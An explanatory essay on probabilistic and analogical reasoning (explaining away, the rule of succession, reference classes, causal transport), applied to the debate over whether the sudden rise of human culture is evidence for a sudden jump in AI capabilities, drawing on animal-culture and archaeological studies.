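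People also make the opposite error. When they learn that one cause was definitely present, they lower their estimate of the other, but Cruz and colleagues note that they usually do so by less than the probabilities require. One forecaster could therefore stop counting the human jump as evidence too early, because of an explanation that might be true, while another who has good evidence for that explanation could keep giving the jump too much weight.

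### When the causes are connected

Everything so far assumes that G and M are independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. Without this assumption, an explanation can leave the forecaster's probability below its starting value or well above it.

*A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* works through an example with a lawn sprinkler. The probability that the sprinkler has been running starts at 0.30, rises to 0.43 when we see wet grass, and falls to 0.19 when we learn that it has also rained. It ends up below 0.30 because of the link between rain and clouds, not because of the wet grass. In the example, the sprinkler runs half the time under clear skies but only a tenth of the time when it is cloudy, so rain, which suggests clouds, also suggests that the sprinkler stayed off. If we had learned about the rain but not the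 grass, the probability would have been 0.18.

To use the human jump as evidence against a jump in AI, someone would have to argue that evolution was less likely to waste learning in a world where intelligence generally tends to jump. Pope does not argue this, and his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

A connection in the other direction is easier to imagine. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, showed that confirming one cause can sometimes increase belief in another. Cruz and colleagues give the example of a fever carried by several kinds of mosquito. If two kinds rarely bite but nearly always bite together, a patient with the fever who finds a bite from one should become more confident that the other has bitten them too.

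Suppose instead that G makes mechanisms like M more common. Say M is present 34 percent of the time if G is real and 14 percent if it isn't, which keeps its overall chance at 0.20. The jump then raises the probability of G to 0.74, and confirming M lowers it only to 0.52, rather than to 0.31. Almost all of the remaining support comes from the discovery of M. Someone who sees human culture as one instance of a wider tendency for learning systems to find ways around their constraints will reason like this. They can accept Pope's whole account of the human jump and still think the human case is evidence about AI. They disagree with him about whether G and M are independent, and more detail about how culture works won't settle that.

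### Would a gradual history have changed our minds?

Mowshowitz's objection to Pope was that a gradual human history would have changed our beliefs about AI, so the actual history must be evidence too. (In his imagined history, people also strive mainly to spread their genes, but that bears on alignment and not on speed.)

His inference follows from a theorem. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) explains that our current belief must equal the average of the beliefs we might hold after seeing some evidence, weighted by how likely we are to end up with each. If one outcome would lower our confidence, the opposite outcome has to raise it. But the two changes need not be the same size, because a large but very unlikely fall can balance a tiny rise that is almost certain.

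In the two-cause example, a forecaster who doesn't know whether M was present gives a jump a probability of 0.38. Seeing the jump raises the probability of G from 0.30 to 0.65, while seeing no jump would have lowered it to 0.08. Mowshowitz's reasoning works well here because a gradual history was quite possible, so the forecaster learns a lot from finding out that it didn't happen.

Now suppose the forecaster knows from the start that M was present. The probability of a jump is then 0.96. A gradual history would still have reduced G to 0.08, as before, because G, if real, would still have failed to produce a jump. But the jump that actually happened raises G only from 0.30 to 0.31. Mowshowitz could therefore be right about the imagined gradual history even if Pope is right about the mechanism. His counterfactual shows that the jump was substantial evidence before anybody knew about the mechanism,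 but only very slight evidence afterwards.

Pope replied that Mowshowitz had described a nearly impossible world. It would break almost all his models of how optimizing processes gain capabilities, and he would have to build new ones before he could say what to expect of AI. Mowshowitz didn't find that world so strange. He thought he could write a novel set in it, with a culture that honored people for having descendants and therefore developed slowly. Another commenter objected that being able to write a novel about a world doesn't make it plausible.

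Mowshowitz conceded that if evolution's path was sufficiently "overdetermined", meaning that it was bound to turn out much as it did, there is no reason to cite it as evidence, and people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. He added that people bring up evolution because, for most of them, those mechanisms were not at all obvious until they looked at the result.

But a jump can be overdetermined in two ways. Pope thinks this one was inevitable because M was present and M nearly always works. If so, the jump is useless as evidence for G. The jump might instead have been inevitable because something else would have caused one without M. Mowshowitz leans partly toward this second view. He thinks that if our ancestors had missed the jump they made but had kept growing more intelligent, they would have made a somewhat different one later. That would support his side, because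 something besides M must then have favored a jump, and it may favor one in AI development too.

Mowshowitz also wondered whether Pope had already absorbed the evidence from evolution by some other route, and so couldn't see why people kept citing it. This raises a problem with the 0.95 in the example, because nobody estimated how reliably culture produces jumps before knowing that humans had made one. If a forecaster's only reason for thinking that M would cause a jump is that a jump followed, then using the 0.95 to dismiss the jump as evidence is circular. An estimate that didn't rely on the jump might be lower. If M would have produced a jump only half the time, learning that it was present would leave G at 0.44. Pope does have a separate argument for a high figure, since he calculates how much each generation was losing from the speed of learning in brains.

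### A class with several cases

Soares had one real example, but most reference classes have more. The simplest way to forecast from several cases is Laplace's rule of succession. If an outcome occurred in k of n past cases, its chance in the next case is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, derives the rule by assuming that the cases are independent, that the outcome has the same unknown chance in each, and that every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. With no past cases, the rule gives 1/2.

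Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He counted 1,826,213 days in five thousand years of history and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. Later writers ridiculed him for this, but he had added that the odds are far higher for anyone who knows what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing is about to stop it. Finding a mechanism strengthened that forecast because the mechanism will still be operating tomorrow.

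The rule also works for cases that are "exchangeable", which Zabell defines to mean that rearranging the outcomes among the cases would not change their joint probability. A forecaster who knows only that five past cases belong to the same class can treat them as exchangeable. The forecaster can no longer do so after learning that one case contained a powerful local mechanism, because a jump was much more likely in that case than in the others.

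Suppose a jump could have happened on five occasions and happened on four of them. The rule of succession puts the probability of a jump in a new case at (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 0.71. The forecaster then finds that one of the jumps had a sufficient local cause that is absent from the new case, and removes that jump from the class. That leaves three jumps in four cases, and the estimate falls only to (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The change is small because other cases remain. If the explained jump had been the only case in the class, removing it would have reduced the estimate from 0.67 to 0.50.

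The forecaster then finds a local cause for each of the other three jumps and removes those cases too. Only the case without a jump is left, so the rule gives (0 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.33, which is lower than the 0.50 it would give someone who knew of none of the five cases. The estimate is lower even though the forecaster has found no evidence against jumps, because only the cases with jumps were explained and removed. Perhaps a plague or a war prevented a jump in the fifth case, and no such obstacle exists today. If so, that case should also be removed, which would return the estimate to 0.50.

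This bias is easy to fall into because people set out to explain great upheavals, not centuries in which little changed. A larger class of cases won't remove it. For 100 cases, 70 of them jumps, the rule gives 0.70. If historians find a convincing local explanation for nine in ten of the jumps, those jumps are dropped, and nobody examines the other 30 cases, then 7 jumps and 30 non-jumps remain and the estimate falls to 8/39, or 0.21. Some of those explanations may be wrong, since people who already know that a jump happened can usually find something that seems to have led up to it.

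*Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that no honest plan for gathering evidence can be expected to move our beliefs in a particular direction. Its example is the witch trials described by the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof of an accused woman's guilt, but so was a virtuous one, since witches pretend to be good. A forecaster who sets out to explain only jumps also knows in advance which way the estimate will move, so the principle rules out this procedure, just as it rules out any quick appeal to Mowshowitz's counterfactual.

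The figure of 0.33 could still be correct, but only if the forecaster decided what counts as a local cause or obstacle before looking at the outcomes, and then searched all five cases equally hard. If that search found local causes for the four jumps, and neither a cause nor an obstacle in the fifth case, then the fifth would be the only case that resembled the new one, and it would be fair to count it alone.

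## Which differences between two cases block an inference from one to the other?

Any two cases differ in countless ways, and most of the differences don't matter. A forecaster who sets aside four past jumps because they don't resemble the new case is judging which differences matter. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how to make that judgment.

In *The Logic of Chance*, the logician John Venn supposes that nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira become less healthy there, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis who go there get better. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. The two figures could both be accurate, but they support opposite decisions about whether his doctor should send him to Madeira. This is the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the rates alone don't determine which class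 to use.

Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as frequency within a class, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis in Madeira, if we have enough data on them. But we could also narrow the class by age or occupation, and we may have figures for each of these but none for the combination.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the main rivals to Reichenbach's theory of probability, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers had thought it arose only for people who define probability as Reichenbach did. Hájek suggests treating every probability as conditional. Smith then has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two don't conflict. His doctor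 still has to act on one of them, and Hájek accepts that this part of the problem remains.

### Dividing a class

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, proposed dividing a class by every factor that changes the probability of the outcome, and stopping when no further division would change it. He called the resulting classes homogeneous. He also wanted them to be as broad as possible, to avoid wasting data by dividing on factors that make no difference.

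A factor can matter at first and stop mattering once we know something else. Suppose someone surveys 200 towns that each had two bakeries and counts those where one bakery's sales jumped. Half the towns are built mostly of timber and half mostly of brick.

| | One bakery burned down | Neither burned down | All towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 36 jumps in 40 towns (90%) | 3 in 60 (5%) | 39 in 100 (39%) |
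| Brick | 18 in 20 (90%) | 4 in 80 (5%) | 22 in 100 (22%) |
| Both | 54 in 60 (90%) | 7 in 140 (5%) | 61 in 200 (30.5%) |

Sales jumped in more of the timber towns (39 percent) than the brick ones (22 percent) because timber towns have more fires. Among towns that had a fire, the rate is 90 percent for timber and brick alike, and among the others it is 5 percent for both. The fire therefore screens off the timber, meaning that once we know whether a bakery burned down, knowing what the town is made of doesn't change the probability of a jump. The timber does not screen off the fire, since even within timber towns a fire raises the rate from 5 percent to 90.

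Under Salmon's rule, we should therefore divide these towns by fire, not by building material. On this view, a mechanism is a reason to divide a class. A baker in a timber town with no fire should start from 5 percent rather than 39 or 30.5 percent. She is still taking an outside view, because she is counting past cases.

The rule must be restricted to factors that the forecaster can identify without knowing the outcome. Dividing the towns by whether sales jumped would produce two perfectly homogeneous classes, but the division would be useless. Meeting this restriction is harder with historical transitions, because a historian who lists a society as "ready for industry" may be relying on the fact that it industrialized.

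No one can check that a class is homogeneous, either. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the class, so no finite amount of data can verify it. Dividing a class also quickly leaves too few cases in each group. Eight yes-or-no factors make 256 groups, more than the 172 roads in Flyvbjerg's study, and three factors make eight groups, more than the number of transitions on anyone's list of great transitions. The paper argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A forecast about the arrival of powerful AI is an individual case. The forecaster can make only a few divisions, and needs some knowledge of causes to choose them.

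### Analogies and their causes

With only one past case, there is no set of cases to divide, and the forecast becomes an argument by analogy. David Hume thought that every difference between the cases weakens such an argument, and John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant strengthens it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why we can't simply count similarities and differences. In one of its examples, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same color as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

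In 1966, Mary Hesse instead set conditions on causes. In the known case, the feature we want to predict must be causally connected to the features that the two cases share. The analogy also fails if the new case lacks something essential to those causes. For example, physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid, whose total amount stays the same as it flows. Hesse argued that they could no longer accept the analogy once they discovered that this isn't true of heat.

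Hesse's conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted electricity in the laboratory. He listed twelve properties that lightning and electricity shared, such as their color, crooked path and power to melt metal, but he knew of no causal connection between any of these and an attraction to points. Hesse's other condition is also too strict if we apply it without asking what the analogy is for. Rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, which seems like an essential difference. Yet a square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, and this is a good reason to guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area.

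Paul Bartha's 2010 account avoids this difficulty by starting from the particular inference. We first spell out how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the known case, then ask whether the new case lacks anything that this connection depended on. Bartha calls such a lack a critical disanalogy. Other differences, however large, don't block the inference.

Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this analogy supports the possibility of life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago better than it supports the possibility of life there today, because Mars was warmer then and cold makes life harder. This is true even though Mars today, which is very cold, resembles Antarctica more closely.

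Pope claims that the human jump drew on a reserve of wasted learning that AI developers lack. In Bartha's terms, this would be a critical disanalogy. Brains consist of cells and AI systems run on chips, but this much more obvious difference would matter only if the human jump had depended on something that cells can do and chips can't.

An analogy can also show that an idea deserves investigation without making it more probable. Pope rejects this use of evolution too, asking in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* why anyone without the human example would pick out the very specific idea that AI will suddenly become general just as every alignment method fails. That is a fair question for someone whose only reason is the human example, but it has less force against Soares, who has a separate argument about what capable systems have in common.

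### Does a missing mechanism count against a jump?

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of losing a reason for a conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses his terms for them. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the original reason's support for the conclusion but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. For example, suppose an object looks red, and you then learn that a red light is shining on it. You can no longer conclude from its appearance that it is red, but you have no reason to think it isn't, since red objects also look red under red light.

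Learning that a past jump had a mechanism missing from the new case weakens the reason to predict a new jump, but it is not itself evidence that no jump will happen.

But a forecaster can sometimes learn more than this if the reference class also includes cases without the mechanism. In the survey, 140 towns had no fire, and sales jumped in only seven of them. A baker who started with the overall rate of 30.5 percent should lower her estimate to 5 percent when she learns that both bakeries in her town are still standing. Her evidence that a jump is less likely without a fire comes from those 140 towns, and she could not have got it by studying the fires more closely.

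Judea Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim have worked out general rules for carrying a result from one population to another. They call this transporting the result. For a mechanism that is either present or absent, the simplest version of their formula is:

P*(jump) = Σₘ P(jump | m) × P*(m)

Here m is the state of the mechanism. The starred probabilities belong to the new case, and the unstarred one comes from past cases. We multiply the rate of jumps among past cases that had the mechanism by the chance that the new case has it. We then multiply the rate among past cases that lacked the mechanism by the chance that the new case lacks it, and add the two results. If the baker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her rival's shop will burn down this year, her forecast is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135.

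The formula assumes that the two populations differ only in how common the mechanism is. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes how economists use a similar method and where it can go wrong. If smaller classes help students more when teachers are good, we can predict the benefit in a new district by adjusting for the quality of its teachers. But the same factor might work differently in the new place. Extra lessons may help students in one district, yet harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help. Adjusting for the number of students who take extra lessons would then make the forecast worse. (People may also change how they behave in response to a new policy, which is the core of what economists call the Lucas critique.)

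Suppose the survey had covered only the 60 towns where a bakery burned down. The rate of jumps with a fire is still 54 out of 60. The rate without one is 0 out of 0, which is undefined. If the baker is certain there will be no fire, the formula reduces to P(jump | no fire), and the survey is compatible with any value from 0 to 1. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of fire, her forecast could be as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.99. Surveying another thousand towns with fires would not narrow that range.

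A forecaster can easily fill this gap without noticing. One who applies the 90 percent rate to a town without a fire assumes that the fires made no difference, while one who concludes that sales won't jump assumes that only fires make them jump. The survey supports neither assumption, so the baker needs another source for her figure. In the earlier example with two causes, that source was the forecaster's initial belief in a general tendency toward jumps, which gave a new jump a 24 percent chance.

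If Pope is right about the mechanism, we can't use the human jump to estimate how often jumps happen without that mechanism, so we can't infer from it that AI will progress smoothly.

Other animals are a poor guide to AI, so they do little to fill the gap. Chimpanzees and crows have never built up a culture like ours or had a jump like ours, but on Pope's account they have the reserve and have never found a way to use it, whereas AI developers have little reserve to begin with.

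### Steel's circle

To use the transport formula, a forecaster must know whether the new case has the mechanism. This can be hard to find out, for a reason the philosopher Daniel Steel set out in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott explains it clearly in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

Scientists often test a chemical on animals because they can't test it on people. If they assumed that the results carry over unless they knew of a reason why not, the inference would look safest where they knew least, because they would know of the fewest differences. It would be better to check that the chemical acts by the same mechanism in both species. But if they knew enough about people to check every step, they would already know whether the chemical harms people and wouldn't need the animals, a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle.

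His solution is to compare only the stages where a difference is likely to matter. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mold that cause liver cancer in rats, though experiments had not found that they cause cancer in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins have more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Nobody could ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter.

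Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also damaged DNA in human cells in the laboratory much as it did in living rats. The researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans, although they had not traced the whole process in a living person.

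Late stages are especially useful for such comparisons. If the poison can cause cancer only through one late step, and exposure leads to that step in humans, then any differences at earlier steps have not stopped the process, and the researchers don't need to know what those differences are.

In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala calls Steel's method the best analysis of such inferences so far and finds it close in spirit to older work on analogy. He also suggests that some good extrapolations may not involve tracing a process.

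Khosrowi doubts that the method will help much with forecasts. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, and researchers wanted to know whether the aflatoxins had caused it. A forecaster usually wants to know the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do the same in another. People there might use the nets for fishing instead. If nobody in the second region has ever owned a net, its health records can't be used to compare people with and without nets. Handing out nets would answer the question, but it would also make the first region's results unnecessary.

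The charity can still test parts of the process. It could try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. Both tests would provide some evidence, though the answers might be unreliable, since people may overestimate how carefully they would follow instructions or say whatever they think will get them a free net.

AI forecasters are in much the same position as the charity. No AI has yet made a jump like the human one, so the record of AI progress can't show directly what would produce one. But some parts of the process can be studied separately. Pope, for example, estimated how little AI developers would gain by recovering the computing they had used on earlier models.

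Steel's circle is also less of a problem for Pope than for Soares. To argue that two cases share a mechanism, Soares has to match every stage that matters, or find a late stage whose match makes it unnecessary to compare the others, while Pope can argue that the mechanism is absent by finding one indispensable stage that is missing. Researchers who knew how well mice detoxify aflatoxin, for example, could see why mice might be safe from it without studying every later step. But they had ruled out only one route to cancer, and mice that are safe from aflatoxin can still get cancer from something else.

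### Comparing causal models

Pope proposes a procedure for cases that share some of their causes and not others:

1. Build one causal model of human evolution and another of AI development.
2. Use what happened in human evolution to update the unknown quantities in the first model.
3. Wherever the same quantity appears in the second model, update it there too.
4. See how the second model's forecast changes.

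Pope grants that evolution and AI development have causes in common. In both, for instance, a more powerful learning process that runs for longer makes more progress. In his model of AI development, this means progress will continue along its current path as developers add computing. In his model of evolution, culture suddenly made about a billion times more learning usable, so the same principle leads to an enormous jump. Because the jump is consistent with a principle he already accepted, it hardly changes his forecast for AI.

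Mowshowitz had noticed that Pope often cites similarities between humans and AI when they favor good outcomes, and saw little difference between this and citing evolution. Pope's procedure gives him an answer, because he thinks brains and AI systems learn from data in ways that share important causes. People learn from far less text than GPT-4 did, so he infers that designs needing far less data must exist. This is new information about AI, whereas he thinks he learns nothing new from evolution's results.

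Pope concludes that the structure of the two causal models, not the degree of similarity, determines which inferences are sound. The Mars example supports him, since the closer match gave the weaker argument. But Franklin had no causal model of lightning, and his long list of similarities led him to the right answer. A similarity also helped the pharmacologist Schaumann in 1934, when he was testing drugs meant to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might relieve pain as morphine does, and it did. The degree of similarity can therefore matter when we know little about the causes, because similarities are often our best evidence that two cases share a causal structure.

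Yudkowsky's own record shows the danger of dismissing such clues. In 2008 he ridiculed the hope that a neural network would be intelligent because it resembled the brain, likening it to building a computer in the shape of a little person and waiting for it to walk. All the leading AI systems now use neural networks. The resemblance was a better clue than he allowed, although it didn't prove that neural networks would work, and researchers had to discover a great deal else before they did.

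Pope's procedure also depends on having the right causes in both models. If some unknown cause affected human evolution and also affects AI development, neither model includes it, and the procedure can't update it. As in the earlier example with a third cause, this omission does no harm if the mechanism Pope describes was enough by itself. If it wasn't, the unknown cause may have produced the rest of the effect, and we couldn't tell that from Pope's models.

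## Is the mechanism behind the human jump known, and is it absent from AI?

Pope's comparison of causal models depends on the accuracy of his account of what happened to our ancestors. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), considers that account somewhere between speculative and wrong. If he is right, the absent-mechanism argument fails at its first premise, regardless of how AI developers train their systems.

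### Did learning die with the animal?

Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which began to save some of the learning that every generation of animals had built up and then lost at death. Kulveit objects that animals have many ways besides genes to pass things on. Parents teach their young, and the young imitate them. Mothers affect their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb. Some species hand down useful microbes, and a young beaver may inherit a dam. Such channels have evolved again and again, so Kulveit finds it odd that this enormous reserve of learning would have gone untouched.

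His main example is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex behave this way. Kulveit infers that a young monkey can copy a lot from its parents just by watching them. He suspects that if monkeys had the means to collect the reserve but didn't, the reserve wasn't there. The example is weakened by the fact that a neuron that responds to a familiar action may not help a monkey learn an unfamiliar one.

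In Kulveit's alternative, our ancestors used these channels as much as was worthwhile. Then some other change made it more valuable to learn from one's elders, and natural selection widened the channel. Our unusual capacity to absorb knowledge would then be a result of the jump. By comparison, he says, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks they arose because their ancestors had an unused reserve of harmlessness. Natural selection has acted for some ten thousand generations on people who already had culture, so the ways we now differ from chimpanzees may reveal little about how culture began.

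The "something else" may have been culture, which Kulveit describes as a second evolutionary search. Ideas and practices vary, and people copy some of them and drop others. This happens much faster than genetic change, and the ideas outlive the brains that hold them. It led to the use of fire, which made food easier to digest, and to symbolic language and trade. On this view, culture was a new process of discovery as well as a way to save what individual brains had learned.

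He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50 percent. The string holds only about as much information as sixteen typed characters, so an animal with even a modest ability to imitate could pass it on. But some animal would first have to find it among about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and a species might go without it for a very long time. Once found, it would spread fast. If one individual in 10,000 knew the spell and each generation of them left 50 percent more successors than everyone else, they would be a majority within about 23 generations.

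Kulveit doesn't claim that this is what happened. He thinks we can't tell whether the human jump was more like widening a channel or stumbling on a string, and a string is much more likely to produce a sudden change. A string would also fit Yudkowsky's view that small changes with very large effects exist and that AI developers may find one.

### Full channels and open ones

Pope replied that the channels on Kulveit's list were already roughly full. A full channel gives each generation a fixed advantage but doesn't affect how fast the species improves. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation, and parents can also pass on up to 50 units of learned information. After 1,000 generations, the species has 1,050 units instead of 1,000, and after 10,000 it has 10,050 instead of 10,000. If the learned information could instead keep growing by five units per generation, the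 species would have 6,000 units after 1,000 generations and 60,000 after 10,000.

This account is better than the one in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* because it no longer requires other animals to lose everything they learn. But Kulveit did not accept that the channels were full. If mirror neurons carry as much as he thinks, animals must have stopped accumulating learning for another reason, perhaps because they couldn't learn any more or because passing on more wasn't worth it. In his summary of the revised story, many species accumulate some learning, but only humans have crossed a threshold beyond which growth is explosive, and nobody has explained that threshold.

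Jacob Cannell, commenting on Kulveit's post, proposed that culture takes off when people pass on enough new knowledge to make up for what is lost at death, and that only symbolic language can carry enough. Invented figures show how sharp such a threshold could be. Suppose each generation discovers 10 units of knowledge from scratch, loses 5 percent of the stock it inherits, and uses that stock to make further discoveries equal to 4 percent of it. The stock then levels off at 1,000 units, where the 1 percent net loss equals the 10 new units. If the 4 percent rises to 6, the stock has no ceiling. It eventually grows by about 1 percent per generation, which multiplies it by about 21,000 over 1,000 generations.

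A tiny improvement in memory, teaching or language could therefore determine whether a species stays level or takes off. Pope and Kulveit could both be partly right, since the open channel explains the growth and something small and unidentified explains why it began.

### What recent studies of animals have found

Research on animal culture draws much the same distinction between channels that fill up and channels that stay open. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures, epigenetic inheritance (changes in how genes are used that pass to offspring) and other effects of parents on their young. They concluded that animals can also accumulate changes and copy them accurately, so neither ability is likely to explain human success. After weighing seven other explanations, they favored the open-ended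 range of things human culture can contain.

Thomas Morgan, the first author, gives examples in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). A young leafcutter queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and ants have done this for so long that the fungus now differs genetically from its wild relatives. Humpback whale songs grow more complex as they spread. Epigenetic and parental effects also build up over time, but then reach a limit and stop.

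This supports Pope's reply about full channels. But Morgan's explanation of why human culture doesn't stop is a problem for Pope. Morgan suspects that other animals can't easily imagine long sequences of actions with smaller goals nested inside larger ones, such as making breakfast, which involves fetching the pots, cooking the food and watching the temperature. If he is right, the crucial change was in how individuals think, whereas Pope believes that our ancestors' brains improved smoothly and that the jump came from preserving what they learned.

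Two experiments published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they can't work out alone, an ability many researchers had thought only humans have. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar solution. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and none opened one. The researchers then spent about two days training each demonstrator bee, at first putting an extra reward under the blue tab because the bees wouldn't touch it otherwise. Five of the 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned to open the box without ever getting the extra reward.

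Chimpanzees did something similar at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food, they had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while they put the ball in, and push it shut. None of 66 chimpanzees managed this in three months. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill, each after watching it done successfully at least nine times (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024).

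Both results support Kulveit's claim that animals can pass on more than they usually do. But people supplied the inventions. The bees and chimpanzees learned a trick they could not have invented themselves, and nobody observed them adding a further step to it, as a culture must do repeatedly to grow.

Bighorn sheep may come closer to that. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes herds that people moved into areas where earlier populations had died out. The newcomers didn't migrate at first, but over decades their spring migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grass higher up the mountain. However, sheep can only get so good at following grass up a mountain. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) separates this kind of improvement, which makes better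 use of something familiar, from learning to exploit new natural phenomena. Derex thinks human culture stays open-ended because people keep learning to exploit new phenomena.

### What stone tools add

The archaeological record fits poorly with any simple account in which a jump follows once learners can pass on what they know. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, which are simple sharp flakes struck from a stone. They found no gap long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the knowledge. These tools go back about 2.9 million years, and the next major type, which includes hand-axes, appeared about 1.75 million years ago. Early humans and their relatives therefore seem to have passed on a useful skill for more than a million years, or over 50,000 of Pope's twenty-year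 generations, without a jump in their technology.

Pope could call this another full channel. The archaeological evidence for an open one comes much later. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), a review of this period, cites work by Paige and Perreault showing that our ancestors depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) scores 103 Stone Age practices, such as making hand-axes or burying the dead, by the kinds of teaching each would need to survive from one generation to the next. It concludes that people could explain things to one another, perhaps with gestures and some speech, at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was the turning point for modern language.

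These dates depend on judgment. Colagè and d'Errico assumed that people used the simplest method of teaching that would work, and they assigned the scores themselves before consulting other specialists. Even so, if the change took hundreds of thousands of years, it is hard to identify a single moment when the channel opened.

Brains and bodies were also changing during this time. Key describes loops in which better tools brought better food, better food supported larger brains, and larger brains led to better tools. Some of these loops are conjectural, and Key often can't say which change came first. For instance, hand-axes may have required a new bone structure in the hand, or using them may have favored it. Pope needs to separate the brain's contribution, which he thinks was smooth, from culture's. If each kept altering the other, it may not be possible to separate them using the historical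 record.

### Does Pope need to know what started it?

Pope can defend his argument without settling these questions. He later told Kulveit that the reserve was a necessary cause of the jump but needn't have been sufficient. Other conditions must have mattered too, such as paying close attention to other members of one's species and not living entirely in the water. Similarly, the size of a flood depends on how much water was behind the dam, whatever broke it. If AI developers have no such reserve, it doesn't matter that we can't identify what triggered the human jump.

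The defense works if the reserve consisted of learning inside brains, because Pope can compare that with the little AI developers would gain by recovering the computing spent on earlier models. But if Kulveit is right that culture was a new search, the size of the jump depended on what there was to find, and the defense fails. Kulveit asked Pope whether the energy stored in wood counts as part of the reserve, since people had to discover fire before they could use it. If it does, so does everything else that nobody has yet learned to exploit, and that kind of reserve is available to AI systems too.

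So the first premise is only partly secure. The claim that human culture began to accumulate without a ceiling is well supported, but there is much less agreement about why it did. A forecaster who is 70 percent confident in Pope's mechanism should still give the human jump a good part of its original weight, as the earlier two-cause example showed.

### Three ingredients of progress

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience and AI safety, agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it. He disagrees about what humans did next. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, says that progress needs three ingredients:

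1. Generation: people produce ideas and pass them on.
2. Selection: they keep the good ideas and discard the bad ones.
3. Open-ended accumulation: they build new ideas on the ones they kept, with no fixed limit.

Byrnes argues that Pope discusses only the first of the three ingredients, passing on knowledge. Humans pass on far more than other animals do, and AI systems already absorb huge amounts of human writing, so Pope sees no sudden change still to come. Byrnes replies that a system with only this ingredient can keep up with human knowledge and perhaps add a little to it, while people do the selecting, but that a system with all three could go far beyond what humans know.

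Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them any new data. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, also improved without human games to study, but the rules of chess always settled who had won. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, can give an AI learning mathematics similarly reliable feedback. Economics, military strategy and running a business offer no such feedback. People working on these subjects rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together and make sense, which itself improves with practice.

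This affects one way Pope thinks AI could progress quickly, which is by gathering its own data. Pope treats the supply of new data as the main constraint. Byrnes thinks good judgment matters at least as much, because choosing experiments and interpreting their results depend on it. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of data, and some discoveries could be made from published data that nobody has analyzed well.

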